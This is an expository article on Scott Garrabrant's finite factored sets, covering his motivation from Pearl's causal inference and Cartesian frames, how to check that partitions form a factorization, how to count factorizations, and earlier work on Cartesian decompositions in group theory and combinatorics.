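# Factorizations of finite sets: Garrabrant's definition, how to count them and how to use them

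## Why Garrabrant starts from a bare set

A factorization of a finite set is a collection of features such that choosing one value for each feature always picks out exactly one element. Suit and rank form a factorization of a pack of 52 playing cards, because exactly one card has any given suit and rank. The two features present the pack as a product, much as 4 × 13 presents the number 52. Scott Garrabrant, then a mathematician at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI, defined the notion in 2021. He calls a finite set together with one chosen factorization a finite factored set. The definition is purely combinatorial, but Garrabrant wanted to use it for a theory of time and causation that does not need to start from a list of variables.

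Garrabrant published the proposal in stages. In MIRI's *Saving Time* (2021), a preamble dated 18 May, he announced an online talk for the following Sunday. Garrabrant's *Finite Factored Sets* (2021), dated 23 May, is the transcript of that talk. In June he began a longer series of posts with full proofs, and the first post defines factorizations and counts them for sets of up to 25 elements. Garrabrant's *Temporal Inference with Finite Factored Sets* (2021), which he posted on the preprint server arXiv in September, contains almost the same text.

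### Partitions as questions

The theory is built on partitions. A partition divides a set into nonempty, non-overlapping parts that together cover the set. For example, {0, 1, 2, 3} can be divided into small and large numbers, {0, 1} and {2, 3}, or into even and odd numbers, {0, 2} and {1, 3}. In Filan's *Finite Factored Sets with Scott Garrabrant*, a June 2021 interview for the podcast AXRP, Garrabrant suggested reading a partition as a question about an element, with the parts as the possible answers. A partition is also what a statistician would call a variable, but without the labels. Renaming "small" and "large" to "red" and "blue" leaves the partition unchanged.

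The set {0, 1, 2, 3} has 15 partitions. The trivial partition has a single part, so it doesn't distinguish any elements from each other. The discrete partition puts each element in its own part. Of the other 13, seven have two parts and six have three.

One partition is finer than another if it makes every distinction that the other makes. The discrete partition is finer than the small/large partition. Small/large and even/odd are not comparable, since only the first separates 1 from 3 and only the second separates 0 from 1. Garrabrant writes X ≥ Y when X is finer than Y, although most authors write X ≤ Y. He thinks of a partition as an ability to distinguish elements, and the finer partition has more of that ability.

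The common refinement of two partitions puts two elements in the same part exactly when both partitions do. The common refinement of small/large and even/odd is the discrete partition, because knowing whether a number is small or large and whether it is even or odd is enough to identify it.

They also do something stronger. The Cartesian product of two sets is the set of all pairs that take one member from each. Small/large has two parts and even/odd has two parts, so their product has four pairs, and each pair of parts has exactly one number in common:

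| | even {0, 2} | odd {1, 3} |
|---|---|---|
| **small {0, 1}** | 0 | 1 |
| **large {2, 3}** | 2 | 3 |

A factorization is a set of nontrivial partitions whose table has exactly one element in every cell. Most pairs of partitions fail this condition. For example, suppose we replace even/odd with "is it 0?", which splits the set into {0} and {1, 2, 3}. No number is both large and equal to 0, while 2 and 3 are both large and not 0, so one cell is empty and another has two elements.

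A third way to cut the four numbers into two pairs puts the outer numbers {0, 3} in one part and the inner numbers {1, 2} in the other. It forms a correct table with either small/large or even/odd. Nothing in the bare set favors one of these tables over the others.

### What a causal graph takes as given

A causal graph is a diagram in which arrows run from each variable to the variables it directly affects, and no path along the arrows returns to its start. The computer scientist Judea Pearl developed a theory for recovering parts of such a graph from statistics alone. For example, suppose a lawn can be wet by rain or by a sprinkler on a timer. Knowing whether it rained doesn't help you guess whether the sprinkler ran, but wet grass is correlated with both. If wet grass caused the other two, or were in the middle of a causal chain between them, rain and the sprinkler would be correlated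 too, unless two influences happened to cancel exactly. Barring such a cancellation, wet grass causes neither, so we can infer a direction in time using only records of which events occurred together.

Garrabrant calls Pearl's theory a deep advance but objects to its input. Discussions of the theory usually stress the joint probability distribution, which records how likely each combination of values is, but somebody also has to choose the variables. Garrabrant argues that much of the result depends on this choice, which nobody has to defend. His example is a doctor who misidentifies a symptom or misdiagnoses a patient. The doctor's later reasoning may be faultless and still lead to a wrong conclusion, because the variables divide up the situation badly. Garrabrant wants the reasoner to be able to discover such a mistake by comparing different sets of variables.

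Garrabrant illustrates this with a puzzle from the philosopher Nelson Goodman. A symbol is either 0 or 1, and either blue or green. It is "grue" if it is a green 0 or a blue 1. Digit, color and grueness each split the four possible symbols into two pairs, exactly like the three cuts of {0, 1, 2, 3}, and any two of them identify the symbol. Suppose a printer picks digit and color separately and uses blue 80% of the time. Digit and color are then independent, so a causal graph of the two needs no arrow. If we describe the same symbols by digit and grueness instead, the graph needs an arrow or a hidden common cause, because 80% of the 1s are grue but only 20% of the 0s are.

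(Garrabrant uses the word "factorize" for this loose sense of choosing variables too, and he warns that it is not the technical sense. The variables in a causal graph may influence one another. The factors of a factored set have to be independent.)

An obvious remedy is to start with only a set of possible situations and a probability for each, and to count every partition of the set as a variable. Pearl's early methods then fail, because so many partitions are deterministic functions of others. On {0, 1, 2, 3}, for example, small/large and even/odd together determine inner/outer, and the discrete partition determines all the rest. These early methods decide whether two variables need an arrow between them by checking whether the link between them disappears once other variables are held fixed. Suppose X and X′ are exact copies and Z depends on them. Once X is held fixed, X′ can't vary, so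 its link with Z disappears, and holding X′ fixed removes the link between X and Z in the same way. The test therefore gives Z no arrow from either, although Z depends on both, and no causal graph has exactly that pattern.

Garrabrant's claim applies only to the theory as Pearl presents it in the early chapters of the book *Causality*, and only when there are no interventional data, meaning data from setting a variable by hand. If setting X changes X′ but setting X′ leaves X unchanged, we can tell that X affects X′ and not the reverse, even if the two never differ in ordinary records. Garrabrant also told Filan that other parts of Pearl's work allow deterministic variables, but that inferring causes from statistics works much less well there.

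So the argument works against one specific procedure, inference from observation over every variable that a set admits. It does not show that people choose their variables badly in practice. A bare set still involves assumptions, since somebody has to decide which situations count as different. Garrabrant claims only to make fewer assumptions than Pearl, which seems right. Starting from a set also means working with much larger objects. Ten yes-or-no variables make a small causal graph but 1,024 possible situations, and the number of partitions of a set of 1,024 elements is, as Garrabrant put it to Filan, "obnoxiously huge".

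### Loops and coarse copies

In the June post, Garrabrant argues only from Pearl. His other writing from the same weeks shows another motive more clearly, which is that reasoning about agents keeps producing loops in time.

Filan illustrated the problem with the game of Go. A player chooses a move because of what they expect to follow, and the move affects what follows. If the expectation also depends on what actually follows, the arrows form a cycle, which a causal graph cannot contain. Newcomb's problem, a standard puzzle in decision theory, has a similar structure. A predictor fills boxes with money based on a forecast of which boxes someone will take, so the choice seems to come before the filling, although physically it comes after.

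In *Saving Time*, Garrabrant proposes to remove these loops through abstraction. The player's expectation is a coarse version of the outcome, with most of the detail missing. If the coarse and detailed versions can occur at different times, the order becomes coarse outcome, then move, then detailed outcome, with no loop.

A causal graph can't represent this well. The detailed outcome fixes the coarse one, so the natural arrow runs from detailed to coarse, but the Go player needs the reverse. If we draw a path from coarse to detailed anyway, we can then add a second copy of the coarse variable, computed afterward from the detailed outcome. The second copy adds no new freedom to the model, and Garrabrant asks what would stop anyone from swapping the early copy with the late one.

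The swap cannot arise on a bare set, because two partitions that separate the same elements are the same partition, so there is no second copy. Garrabrant described this to Filan as "variable non-realism". In this view, a variable has no reality beyond the information it carries, so if X and X′ carry the same information, it makes no sense to ask which of them Y depends on. He thought this was probably his deepest disagreement with Pearl, though he went back and forth on whether determinism was the crux or a distraction from it.

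Filan fairly objected that expectations can be wrong, so an expectation is not strictly a function of what happens. Garrabrant agreed, but answered that people reason with simplified models, and that two calculators that are not perfectly linked in physics are perfectly linked in any model worth using. That is a decent reason to want a theory that can handle determinism. It is less convincing for the Go player who guesses wrong, and Garrabrant allowed that a noisy forecast might not come before the outcome in his sense.

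### Cartesian frames

Factored sets were his second attempt at these problems. In October 2020 he had begun a series of posts on Cartesian frames, and the slides for Garrabrant (2020), in *Cartesian Frames*, list Pearl's theory of causality among the idea's "conceptual parents", next to game theory and Marcus Hutter's model of an agent. A Cartesian frame consists of a set of options for an agent, a set of options for the environment, and a rule that gives the world resulting from each pair. *Introduction to Cartesian Frames* has a small example in which the agent decides about an umbrella and the environment decides about the weather:

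| | rain | sun |
|---|---|---|
| **umbrella** | umbrella, rain | umbrella, sun |
| **no umbrella** | no umbrella, rain | no umbrella, sun |

The agent picks the row and the environment picks the column. The agent can make sure that it has an umbrella but can't control whether it rains. The frame sets the boundary between agent and environment, and a different frame on the same four worlds can set it elsewhere. Garrabrant already objects to taking variables as given, listing among the faults of older models that they "assume a particular way of carving up the world into variables".

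Different cells of a frame may hold the same world. If all that matters is whether the agent gets wet, three of the four cells become "dry" and one becomes "wet". In *Time in Cartesian Frames*, the last main post of the series, Garrabrant suggested that more might be provable about frames in which the cells sharing a world always form a rectangle, which the three "dry" cells do not. When a frame meets this condition, he wrote, the description of the world is "refined enough to play nicely with the factorization" into agent and environment. He also treated moments in time as partitions of the possible world histories, each finer than the one before, and said he had only touched the surface of the subject.

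Garrabrant told Filan that in late 2020, after finishing the frames, he asked himself what they lacked. A frame starts with a function from pairs of options to worlds. One can define a function as a relation that meets certain conditions. Garrabrant wanted to treat the pairing of options likewise as a bare set that meets certain conditions, where one can change the agent's half and leave the environment's half alone. Working out those conditions led him to factored sets.

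Factored sets and Cartesian frames are closely related. Garrabrant says that a set with two factors, together with a rule that sends each element to a world, is in effect a Cartesian frame. One factor supplies the rows of the umbrella table and the other supplies the columns. The only thing missing is a label marking which factor is the agent. A factored set can also have more than two factors, whereas a frame always has two sides.

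It is less clear whether he meant factored sets to replace frames. Garrabrant writes that factored sets capture "many of the benefits" of frames and succeed with time, where frames mostly fail, but he says this in a part of the paper he labels speculative. He told Filan that he hoped to carry much of the work on frames over to factored sets, though some of it had not translated well. In the frames theory, "is a subagent of" runs in one direction only. His translation gives the subagent and the world interchangeable roles, and he suspected that it had lost something. He also said that factored sets had left him somewhat more confused than before about how to define an agent.

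Garrabrant did not abandon Cartesian frames for factored sets. On 24 September 2021, four months after the talk on factored sets, he announced papers on both theories in a single note (Garrabrant 2021). Daniel Herrmann and Josiah Lopez-Wild had rewritten the frames material for philosophers, and their version, *Cartesian Frames* (2021), presents it as a new framework for decision theory and formal epistemology.

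## How to check that a set of partitions is a factorization

The rule of one element per cell extends from two partitions to any number. Nontrivial partitions of a set S form a factorization if, for every choice of one part from each partition, the chosen parts have exactly one element in common.

Garrabrant states this formally with a map π. Given a set B of partitions of S, π sends each element of S to the list of parts that contain it, one from each partition in B. In symbols, π(s) = ([s]_b for every b in B), where [s]_b is the part of b that contains s. If B partitions playing cards by suit and by rank, π sends the queen of hearts to the pair (hearts, queens), where "hearts" means the set of 13 hearts. B is a factorization when π is a bijection from S to the Cartesian product of the partitions in B, meaning that every possible list comes from exactly one element.

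The definition of a partition can take the same shape. Take some nonempty subsets of S and form their disjoint union, which holds a separate copy of an element for each subset it belongs to. Then send every copy back to its original. The subsets form a partition exactly when this map is a bijection. If two subsets overlap, two copies land on the same element, and if the subsets leave a gap, some element has no copy. Garrabrant gets from this definition to his own by swapping each ingredient for its counterpart and reversing the map:

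| | partition of S | factorization of S |
|---|---|---|
| consists of | subsets of S | partitions of S |
| each of them is | nonempty | nontrivial |
| we combine them by | disjoint union | Cartesian product |
| the bijection runs | from the union to S | from S to the product |

Partitions appear in both columns because a partition consists of subsets and is also the counterpart of a subset. A partition keeps all the elements but ignores some of the differences between them, whereas a subset leaves out some of the elements.

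The rule against trivial partitions is like the convention of not listing 1 among the factors of a number. A trivial partition has only one part to choose, so adding it to a factorization changes nothing. Without the rule, every factorization of a nonempty set would come in two versions, one with the trivial partition and one without. *Factored space models* (Garrabrant, Wache and colleagues, 2024), which presents a later version of the theory, drops the rule. It starts from the product itself, as a set of lists with one entry from each of several finite sets, and allows sets with only one member. An entry from a one-member set never varies, so it causes no problem unless one wants to count factorizations.

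John Wentworth suggested picturing a factored set as a set with a coordinate system. In ordinary space, the x-coordinate divides the points into parallel planes, and those planes are the parts of one factor. Coordinates also have labels and an order, neither of which matters here. Baddeley, Praeger and Schneider use the same kind of object in *Identifying Cartesian decompositions preserved by transitive permutation groups*, and state that two ways of identifying a set with a product give the same set of partitions exactly when they differ only in the names of the values and the order of the coordinates.

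### Four checks

To test a proposed set of partitions, we can go through four checks in this order:

1. No partition is trivial.
2. The numbers of parts multiply to |S|, the number of elements in S.
3. Within each partition, all parts have the same size.
4. Every choice of one part from each partition leaves exactly one common element.

The definition consists of the ban on trivial partitions and the check on common elements. The two checks between them follow from the definition and are worth doing early because they only require counting.

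The product rule follows from the bijection, since there are as many elements as lists, and the number of lists is the product of the numbers of parts. The rule about sizes takes one more step, which *The geometry of diagonal groups* (Bailey, Cameron and colleagues, 2020) uses for pairs of partitions. Let p be a part of a factor b. Each way of choosing one part from every other factor picks out exactly one element of p, and each element of p is picked out by exactly one such choice. So p has as many elements as there are choices, which is |S| divided by the number of parts of b. This number is the same for every part of b. For example, every suit has 13 cards because there are 13 ranks.

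The last check takes the most work, but for a finite set we need to do only half of it. Once the numbers of parts multiply to |S|, there are as many ways to choose one part from each partition as there are elements, so if the parts in one choice have no common element, those in another must have at least two. It is therefore enough to check that no two elements lie together in every partition, which means that the common refinement of the partitions is the discrete partition.

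The partitions small/large and even/odd of {0, 1, 2, 3} pass all four checks. Neither is trivial, their numbers of parts multiply to the size of the set (2 × 2 = 4), every part has two elements, and their table has one number in each cell.

A grid with two rows and three columns works in the same way:

| | column 1 | column 2 | column 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **row 1** | a | b | c |
| **row 2** | d | e | f |

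The partition into rows is {a, b, c}, {d, e, f}, and the partition into columns is {a, d}, {b, e}, {c, f}. Each of the two rows meets each of the three columns in exactly one element, which accounts for all 2 × 3 = 6 elements. According to *The number of factorizations of an n-element set* (Garrabrant, 2021), an entry in an online encyclopedia of number sequences, any factorization of a six-element set into more than one factor is this grid with the letters rearranged.

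The board game Quarto is an example with more factors. It has 16 pieces, each short or tall, light or dark, round or square, and solid or hollow, with exactly one piece for every combination. The four partitions have two parts each, which gives 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 combinations, and each part contains 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 pieces.

### Sets of partitions that fail

The failed pair from the previous section, small/large and "is it 0?", has the right product, since 2 × 2 = 4. But the parts of "is it 0?", {0} and {1, 2, 3}, have different sizes, so we can reject the pair without checking any intersections.

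A set of partitions can have the right product and equal-sized parts within each partition and still not be a factorization. In the grid of six letters, suppose we keep the two rows but replace the columns with {a, b}, {c, d}, {e, f}. The numbers of parts still multiply to 2 × 3 = 6, each row still has three elements, and each new part has two, like the columns. But a and b are in the same row and the same pair, so neither partition separates them, and no element lies in both {d, e, f} and {a, b}.

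Bailey and colleagues give a subtler example of a pair that fails, using the numbers 1 to 6. One partition is {1, 2}, {3, 4}, {5, 6} and the other is {1, 3}, {2, 5}, {4, 6}. Knowing which part of each partition a number is in identifies the number. The two partitions also have no information in common, meaning that any question that each can answer on its own is trivial. They still aren't a factorization, because every combination of one part from each partition must contain a number. There are 3 × 3 = 9 combinations and only six numbers, so three combinations are empty. For example, no number is in both {1, 2} and {4, 6}.

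It is also not enough to check partitions two at a time. Any two of small/large, even/odd and inner/outer form a factorization of {0, 1, 2, 3}, but all three together do not:

| | even | odd |
|---|---|---|
| **small** | 0 (outer) | 1 (inner) |
| **large** | 2 (inner) | 3 (outer) |

The product would be 2 × 2 × 2 = 8, but half of the eight combinations are empty because the first two partitions determine the third. A number that is small and even, for example, has to be outer. Bailey and colleagues point out that three partitions amount to a Latin square if any two of them form a grid. A Latin square is a square array in which each symbol occurs once in every row and once in every column, and here the symbols are "outer" and "inner". In a factorization with three or more factors, by contrast, two parts from different factors have several elements in common. For instance, four of the Quarto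 pieces are both tall and dark.

The intersections always cover S, because every element lies in one part of each partition and so in one of the intersections. Checking that they cover S therefore doesn't show that the partitions form a factorization. Covering is a real requirement for collections of subsets, which can miss an element. For example, {0, 1}, {2, 3, 4} and {0, 2, 4}, {1, 3} are two partitions of a five-element set. Their intersections are {0}, {1}, {2, 4} and {3}, which cover the set, but 2 and 4 are in the same intersection, so the partitions don't form a factorization. No two partitions of this set do, because 5 is not a product of two smaller numbers.

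### Building one element out of several

Garrabrant's first theorem restates the definition in terms of elements, which are often more convenient to choose in a proof than parts. Let B be a set of nontrivial partitions of S, and assign to each partition in B an element of S, possibly a different one each time. An element s of S agrees with the assignment if, for every b in B, s is in the same part of b as the element assigned to b. Then B is a factorization if and only if every assignment has exactly one element that agrees with it.

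One direction follows from the definition. If B is a factorization, replacing the element assigned to each factor with the part of that factor that contains it gives a choice of one part from each factor, so exactly one element lies in all of those parts.

For the other direction, suppose that every assignment has exactly one agreeing element. Choose one part from each partition. Pick an element from each chosen part, which is possible because parts are nonempty, and assign it to the corresponding partition. The agreeing element lies in all the chosen parts, so no combination is empty. Now suppose that s and t lie in the same part of every partition, and assign s to every partition. Both s and t agree with this assignment, but only one element can, so s = t. So no combination has more than one element, and B is a factorization.

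So two factors never share a part. Suppose T were a part of both b and c. Since b is nontrivial, it has another part T′. If we assign an element of T′ to b and an element of T to c, the agreeing element would have to lie in both T′ and T, which don't overlap.

Garrabrant's chimera function maps each assignment to the element that agrees with it. He gave it that name because it fuses properties of different elements into one. Most of his proofs combine only two elements at a time. For a set C of factors, he writes χ_C(s, t) for the element that agrees with s on the factors in C and with t on all the others.

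Suppose the factors of {0, 1, 2, 3} are size (small/large) and parity (even/odd), and let C contain only size. Then χ_C(0, 3) has the size of 0 (small) and the parity of 3 (odd), so it is 1. Similarly, χ_C(3, 0) is large and even, so it is 2.

The answer depends on the whole factorization, not only on C. If we replace parity with inner/outer, then χ_C(0, 3) must be small like 0 and outer like 3, so it is 0. The instruction "make 3 small and leave everything else alone" therefore gives 1 if "everything else" means parity and 0 if it means inner/outer, and it has no definite meaning on the bare set. Garrabrant wanted this operation of changing one property while keeping the rest when he reworked Cartesian frames.

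Garrabrant lists eleven identities for χ_C that all follow directly from the definition. For example, χ_C(s, s) = s, and χ_C(s, χ_C(t, r)) = χ_C(s, r) because overwriting the same factors twice leaves only the last values. He also applies the function to subsets, where χ_C(T, R) is the set of all χ_C(t, r) with t in T and r in R.

With two factors, a subset T is a rectangle in the table exactly when χ_C(T, T) = T, where C is either factor. The three "dry" cells of the umbrella example fail this test, because combining the row of "no umbrella, sun" with the column of "umbrella, rain" gives "no umbrella, rain", which is wet.

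### Trivial factorizations and the number of factors

Garrabrant calls a factorization trivial if it has at most one factor, and he shows that every set has exactly one trivial factorization. If a set S has two or more elements, the only factor in its trivial factorization is the discrete partition. This is because choosing one part from each factor must always leave exactly one element, so when there is only one factor, each of its parts must contain exactly one element. S can't have a factorization with no factors, because there would be no parts to choose and all of S would be left.

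The only partition of a one-element set has one part, so it is trivial and can't be a factor. The only candidate is the empty set of partitions, and it is a factorization because choosing no parts leaves exactly one element, as the definition requires. This confused people at Garrabrant's talk, and Filan at first thought that a one-element set should have no factorizations.

The empty set has exactly one partition, the one with no parts. It counts as nontrivial under Garrabrant's definition, because a trivial partition has exactly one part. A set containing only this partition satisfies the definition vacuously, since there is no part to choose. The empty set of partitions fails, because it allows one choice, the empty one, and no element matches it. So the empty set has one factor, while a one-element set has none. This fits the arithmetic, because a product of no numbers is 1 and a product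 can only be 0 if one of its factors is 0.

If |S| is a prime number p, the factors' numbers of parts must multiply to p and each must be at least 2, so there is only one factor. It has p parts, so it is the discrete partition, and S has only the trivial factorization.

More generally, the same argument shows that if |S| is a product of k primes, counting repetitions, a factorization has at most k factors, because a product of k primes can't also be a product of more than k whole numbers greater than 1. Garrabrant had first derived a limit of 2 to the power 2^|S|, which he called "horrible", from the fact that a factorization is a set of sets of subsets of S. For four elements, that limit is 65,536 factors, but the actual maximum is two.

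We can always reach the better bound, because we can label the elements with coordinates that each take a prime number of values. A pack of cards has 52 = 2 × 2 × 13 elements, so it allows three factors. One such factorization is color, rank, and whether the suit is major (spades or hearts) or minor (diamonds or clubs). Color and major/minor together determine the suit, so replacing them with their common refinement gives the factorization into suit and rank.

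Garrabrant suggested ordering factorizations by this kind of merging, so that one factorization is finer than another if merging factors of the first gives the second. He was unsure whether any two factorizations then have a least common refinement or a greatest common coarsening, as partitions do. On the four-element set, two factorizations can lack a common refinement. Small/large with even/odd is one factorization and small/large with inner/outer is another. Each already has two factors, the maximum for this set, so no factorization is finer than both.

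## How to count the factorizations of a set

The set {0, 1, 2, 3} has four factorizations:

- the discrete partition alone
- small/large and even/odd
- small/large and inner/outer
- even/odd and inner/outer

The list is complete because the numbers of parts in a factorization's factors must multiply to 4. A factorization is therefore either the discrete partition alone or two partitions that each divide the set into two pairs, and only three partitions do this.

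Listing the factorizations of a set soon becomes impractical, but counting them takes only arithmetic. A set of six elements has 61 factorizations, and a set of 12 has more than 13 million.

### Filling a grid

It is easiest to count factorizations one type at a time. The type of a factorization is the unordered list of how many parts each factor has. For example, to count the factorizations of a 12-element set with type 2, 2, 3, we can use a block of cells that is two cells long, two wide and three high. We can put the elements into the cells, one in each, in 12! = 479,001,600 ways. Every filling gives a factorization of this type, in which one factor groups the elements by their position along the length, another by their position along the width, and the third by their height.

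Many fillings give the same factorization. We can reorder the positions along each direction without changing which elements share a position, and there are 2! × 2! × 3! = 24 ways to do so. The length and the width have the same number of positions, so we can also swap them, which doubles the number of ways to 48. No two of these 48 rearrangements give the same filling, so the fillings come in groups of exactly 48, and the number of factorizations is 479,001,600 / 48 = 9,979,200.

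The same reasoning works for any type. We start with n!, divide by a! for each factor with a parts, and divide by m! for each group of m factors with equally many parts. Adding up the results for all types gives the number of factorizations of an n-element set. Garrabrant writes Fact(S) for the set of all factorizations of S, so we can write |Fact(n)| for this number:

|Fact(n)| = sum over all types of n! / (product of a!^m · m!)

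The product runs over the different numbers a in the type, and m is how often a occurs.

For n = 6 there are two types. The type 6 gives 6!/6! = 1, and the type 2, 3 gives 720/(2 × 6) = 60, so the total is 61. In his On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences (OEIS) entry, A338681, Garrabrant calculates the 60 as 10 × 6. There are 10 ways to split six elements into two rows of three, and then six ways to pair elements across the rows to form the columns.

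For n = 12 there are four types:

| type | calculation | factorizations |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 12!/12! | 1 |
| 2, 6 | 12!/(2! · 6!) | 332,640 |
| 3, 4 | 12!/(3! · 4!) | 3,326,400 |
| 2, 2, 3 | 12!/(2! · 2! · 3! · 2!) | 9,979,200 |
| total | | 13,638,241 |

A set of 12 elements has only 4,213,597 partitions, and 12 is the smallest size at which the factorizations outnumber the partitions. The next table compares the two for some of the sizes in Garrabrant's table, which goes up to 25:

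| elements | types | factorizations | partitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 4 | 15 |
| 6 | 2 | 61 | 203 |
| 8 | 3 | 1,681 | 4,140 |
| 9 | 2 | 5,041 | 21,147 |
| 10 | 2 | 15,121 | 115,975 |
| 11 | 1 | 1 | 678,570 |
| 12 | 4 | 13,638,241 | 4,213,597 |
| 14 | 2 | 8,648,641 | 190,899,322 |
| 16 | 5 | 181,880,899,201 | 10,480,142,147 |
| 24 | 7 | 4,454,857,103,544,668,620,801 | 445,958,869,294,805,289 |
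| 25 | 2 | 538,583,682,060,103,680,001 | 4,638,590,332,229,999,353 |

The number of partitions grows steadily with n, but the number of factorizations rises and falls because it depends on the ways to write n as a product. A prime p has only the type p, which contributes p!/p! = 1, so the count is 1 for every prime. The count is also lower for 14 than for 12, and lower for 25 than for 24.

Even a single type can contain very many factorizations. The four features of the Quarto pieces are one of 16!/(2!^4 · 4!) = 54,486,432,000 ways to tell 16 objects apart with four yes-or-no questions.

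### Howroyd's recursion

The formula requires a list of all types, which is tedious to write out when n has many divisors. On 11 May 2021 Andrew Howroyd added a recursion to the OEIS entry that needs only the divisors:

- |Fact(n)| = n! · R(n, 0)
- R(1, k) = 1/k!
- R(n, k) = sum of R(n/d, k + 1)/d! over all divisors d of n with d > 1

Here k is the number of factors chosen so far. Each step chooses a number of parts d for the next factor, divides by d!, and leaves n/d for the remaining factors. The type is complete when only 1 is left.

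The recursion goes through the factors of each type in every possible order, and the final 1/k! corrects for this. For example, it reaches the type 2, 2, 3 in three orders (2, 2, 3; 2, 3, 2; and 3, 2, 2). Dividing by 3! gives 3/6 = 1/2, the same as dividing by 2! for the two equal factors.

For n = 4, the divisors greater than 1 are 2 and 4, so:

- R(4, 0) = R(2, 1)/2! + R(1, 1)/4!
- R(2, 1) = R(1, 2)/2! = (1/2)/2 = 1/4
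- R(1, 1) = 1/1! = 1

This gives R(4, 0) = 1/8 + 1/24 = 1/6, and 4! × 1/6 = 4, as in the list at the start.

The OEIS entry starts at n = 1, whereas Garrabrant's table starts at n = 0. In the entry's version of the sum over types, a_j is a number of parts and b_j is how often that number occurs. The last factorial there is misprinted as "b^j!" and should be b_j!.

### Why so many counts end in 1

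Every count in Garrabrant's table ends in the digit 1, except the one for four elements. More generally, Garrabrant notes without proof in the OEIS entry that for any fixed integer k greater than 1, the count leaves remainder 1 when divided by k once the set is large enough.

The 1 comes from the trivial factorization, so we must show that every other type contributes a multiple of k. A type's contribution is n! divided by several smaller factorials. Let t be the sum of the numbers whose factorials we divide by, leaving out any 1! because it changes nothing. For n = 12 and the type 2, 6, we divide by 2! and 6!, so t = 8.

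The product of the smaller factorials divides t!, because t! divided by that product is the number of ways to deal t objects into labeled groups of those sizes. The contribution is therefore a multiple of n!/t!, which is the product of all whole numbers from t + 1 to n. In the example this is 9 × 10 × 11 × 12 = 11,880, and 332,640 is 28 times as much. Among any k consecutive whole numbers, one is a multiple of k, so the contribution is a multiple of k whenever n − t is at least k.

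This always happens once n is large. If a type has at least two factors, the numbers of parts in its factors add up to at most n/2 + 2. The numbers m, which count the factors that have the same number of parts, add up to at most the number of factors, which is at most the base-2 logarithm of n. So t is at most a little more than half of n, and n − t eventually exceeds any fixed k.

### One series for all the counts

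We can also combine all the counts into a single equation:

sum over n ≥ 1 of |Fact(n)|/(n! · n^s) = exp( sum over k ≥ 2 of 1/(k! · k^s) )

The variable s is only a bookkeeping device. Since 1/2^s times 1/3^s is 1/6^s, multiplying two terms multiplies the sizes they stand for.

To derive the equation, write the exponential of the sum as a product of exponentials, one for each k. Since exp(x) = 1 + x + x²/2! + x³/3! + …, the exponential for k is the sum over all m ≥ 0 of

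1/(m! · k!^m · k^(ms))

Each term of the expanded product comes from choosing a number m for each k, with only finitely many of them above zero. Such a choice defines a type with m factors of k parts each. The term contains 1/n^s, where n is the product of all the numbers in the type, and its coefficient is 1/(product of k!^m · m!), which is the number of factorizations of that type divided by n!. Adding the coefficients of the terms with the same n gives |Fact(n)|/n!. For n = 4, the type 4 contributes 1/24 and the type 2, 2 contributes 1/8, which again add up to 1/6 = 4/4!.

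The Bell numbers, which count the partitions of a set, have a very similar series. If B(n) is the number of partitions of an n-element set, then:

sum over n ≥ 0 of B(n) · x^n/n! = exp( sum over k ≥ 1 of x^k/k! )

The two series differ in two ways. The series for partitions uses x^k because multiplying powers of x adds their exponents, and the sizes of the parts add up to n. In a factorization the numbers of parts multiply to n, so we use 1/k^s instead. The sum for partitions starts at k = 1, since a part may have only one element, but the sum for factorizations starts at k = 2, since a factor can't have only one part. Garrabrant describes his sequence in the OEIS as a multiplicative analog of the Bell numbers, and the two series make the analogy exact.

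Setting s = 0 in the first equation shows that the fractions |Fact(n)|/n! add up to e^(e−2), or about 2.05, over all n. Because this sum is finite, |Fact(n)|/n! approaches 0 as n grows, even though the counts can be huge.

### How much of this was new

Group theorists had been studying factorizations of sets for about three decades when Garrabrant found that the sequence counting them was missing from the OEIS. He writes that this surprised him, given how natural factorizations are, and that he added the sequence on 30 April 2021. In his talk that May, he said that the concept didn't seem to have been studied before, and some readers wrongly took the sequence's absence from the OEIS as a sign that the concept was new.

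The concept goes back to Kovács (1989), who called it a "system of product imprimitivity" in *Wreath Decompositions of Finite Permutation Groups*. A permutation group is a collection of rearrangements of a set that contains the reverse of each rearrangement and the result of doing any two in a row. Kovács studied groups that preserve a factorization, meaning that each rearrangement maps every factor to a factor, possibly a different one. He also required that the group can carry any factor to any other, so all factors have the same number of parts.

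Baddeley, Praeger and Schneider dropped this extra condition and introduced the name "Cartesian decomposition". Their 2003 paper illustrates the definition with a grid of two rows and three columns. That definition still allows trivial partitions. Their 2004 paper, *Intransitive Cartesian Decompositions Preserved by Innately Transitive Permutation Groups*, requires "proper" partitions, which makes the definition the same as Garrabrant's. They also use the same map from elements to lists of parts.

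Cartesian decompositions appear in a central result about permutation groups, the O'Nan–Scott theorem. The theorem is about primitive groups, which preserve no partition except the trivial and the discrete one. In the version that Bailey and colleagues give, every finite primitive group falls under one of four cases, and in one of these the group preserves a Cartesian decomposition. They also point out that statisticians who design experiments use partitions in much the same way and call them "factors". If a field trial has exactly one plot for each combination of seed and fertilizer, the partitions of the plots by seed and by fertilizer form a factorization of the set of plots.

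By group theory, the number of factorizations of a given type on an n-element set is n! divided by the number of rearrangements that preserve one of them. For the grid with two rows and three columns, Baddeley and colleagues identify these rearrangements as the ones that permute the rows and the columns separately. There are 2! × 3! = 12 of them, so a six-element set has 720/12 = 60 factorizations of this type.

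Other mathematicians had already published most of the counting. In *On the arithmetic product of combinatorial species* (2005), Maia and Méndez looked for a way to decompose a set that would correspond to writing a number as a product, which is close to how Garrabrant describes a factorization. They defined "k-rectangles", lists of k partitions that present a set as a product, and they state that this definition is equivalent to the Cartesian decompositions of Baddeley, Praeger and Schneider. For a set of n elements, they count n!/(d_1! · … · d_k!) k-rectangles whose partitions have d_1, …, d_k parts, in that order. They also use series with n! · n^s in the denominator.

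In their rectangles, unlike in factorizations, the order of the partitions matters and trivial partitions are allowed. Li (2007) removes both differences in *Prime Graphs and Exponential Composition of Species*. Li proves the ordered count by filling a grid, then divides by k! to count unordered collections of k partitions. More generally, Li proves that the series for the unordered collections is the exponential of the series for whatever structure each partition carries. The theorem excludes partitions with only one part, and when the remaining partitions carry no extra structure, it becomes the equation for |Fact(n)| above. Li used the theorem to count connected graphs that are not products of smaller graphs.

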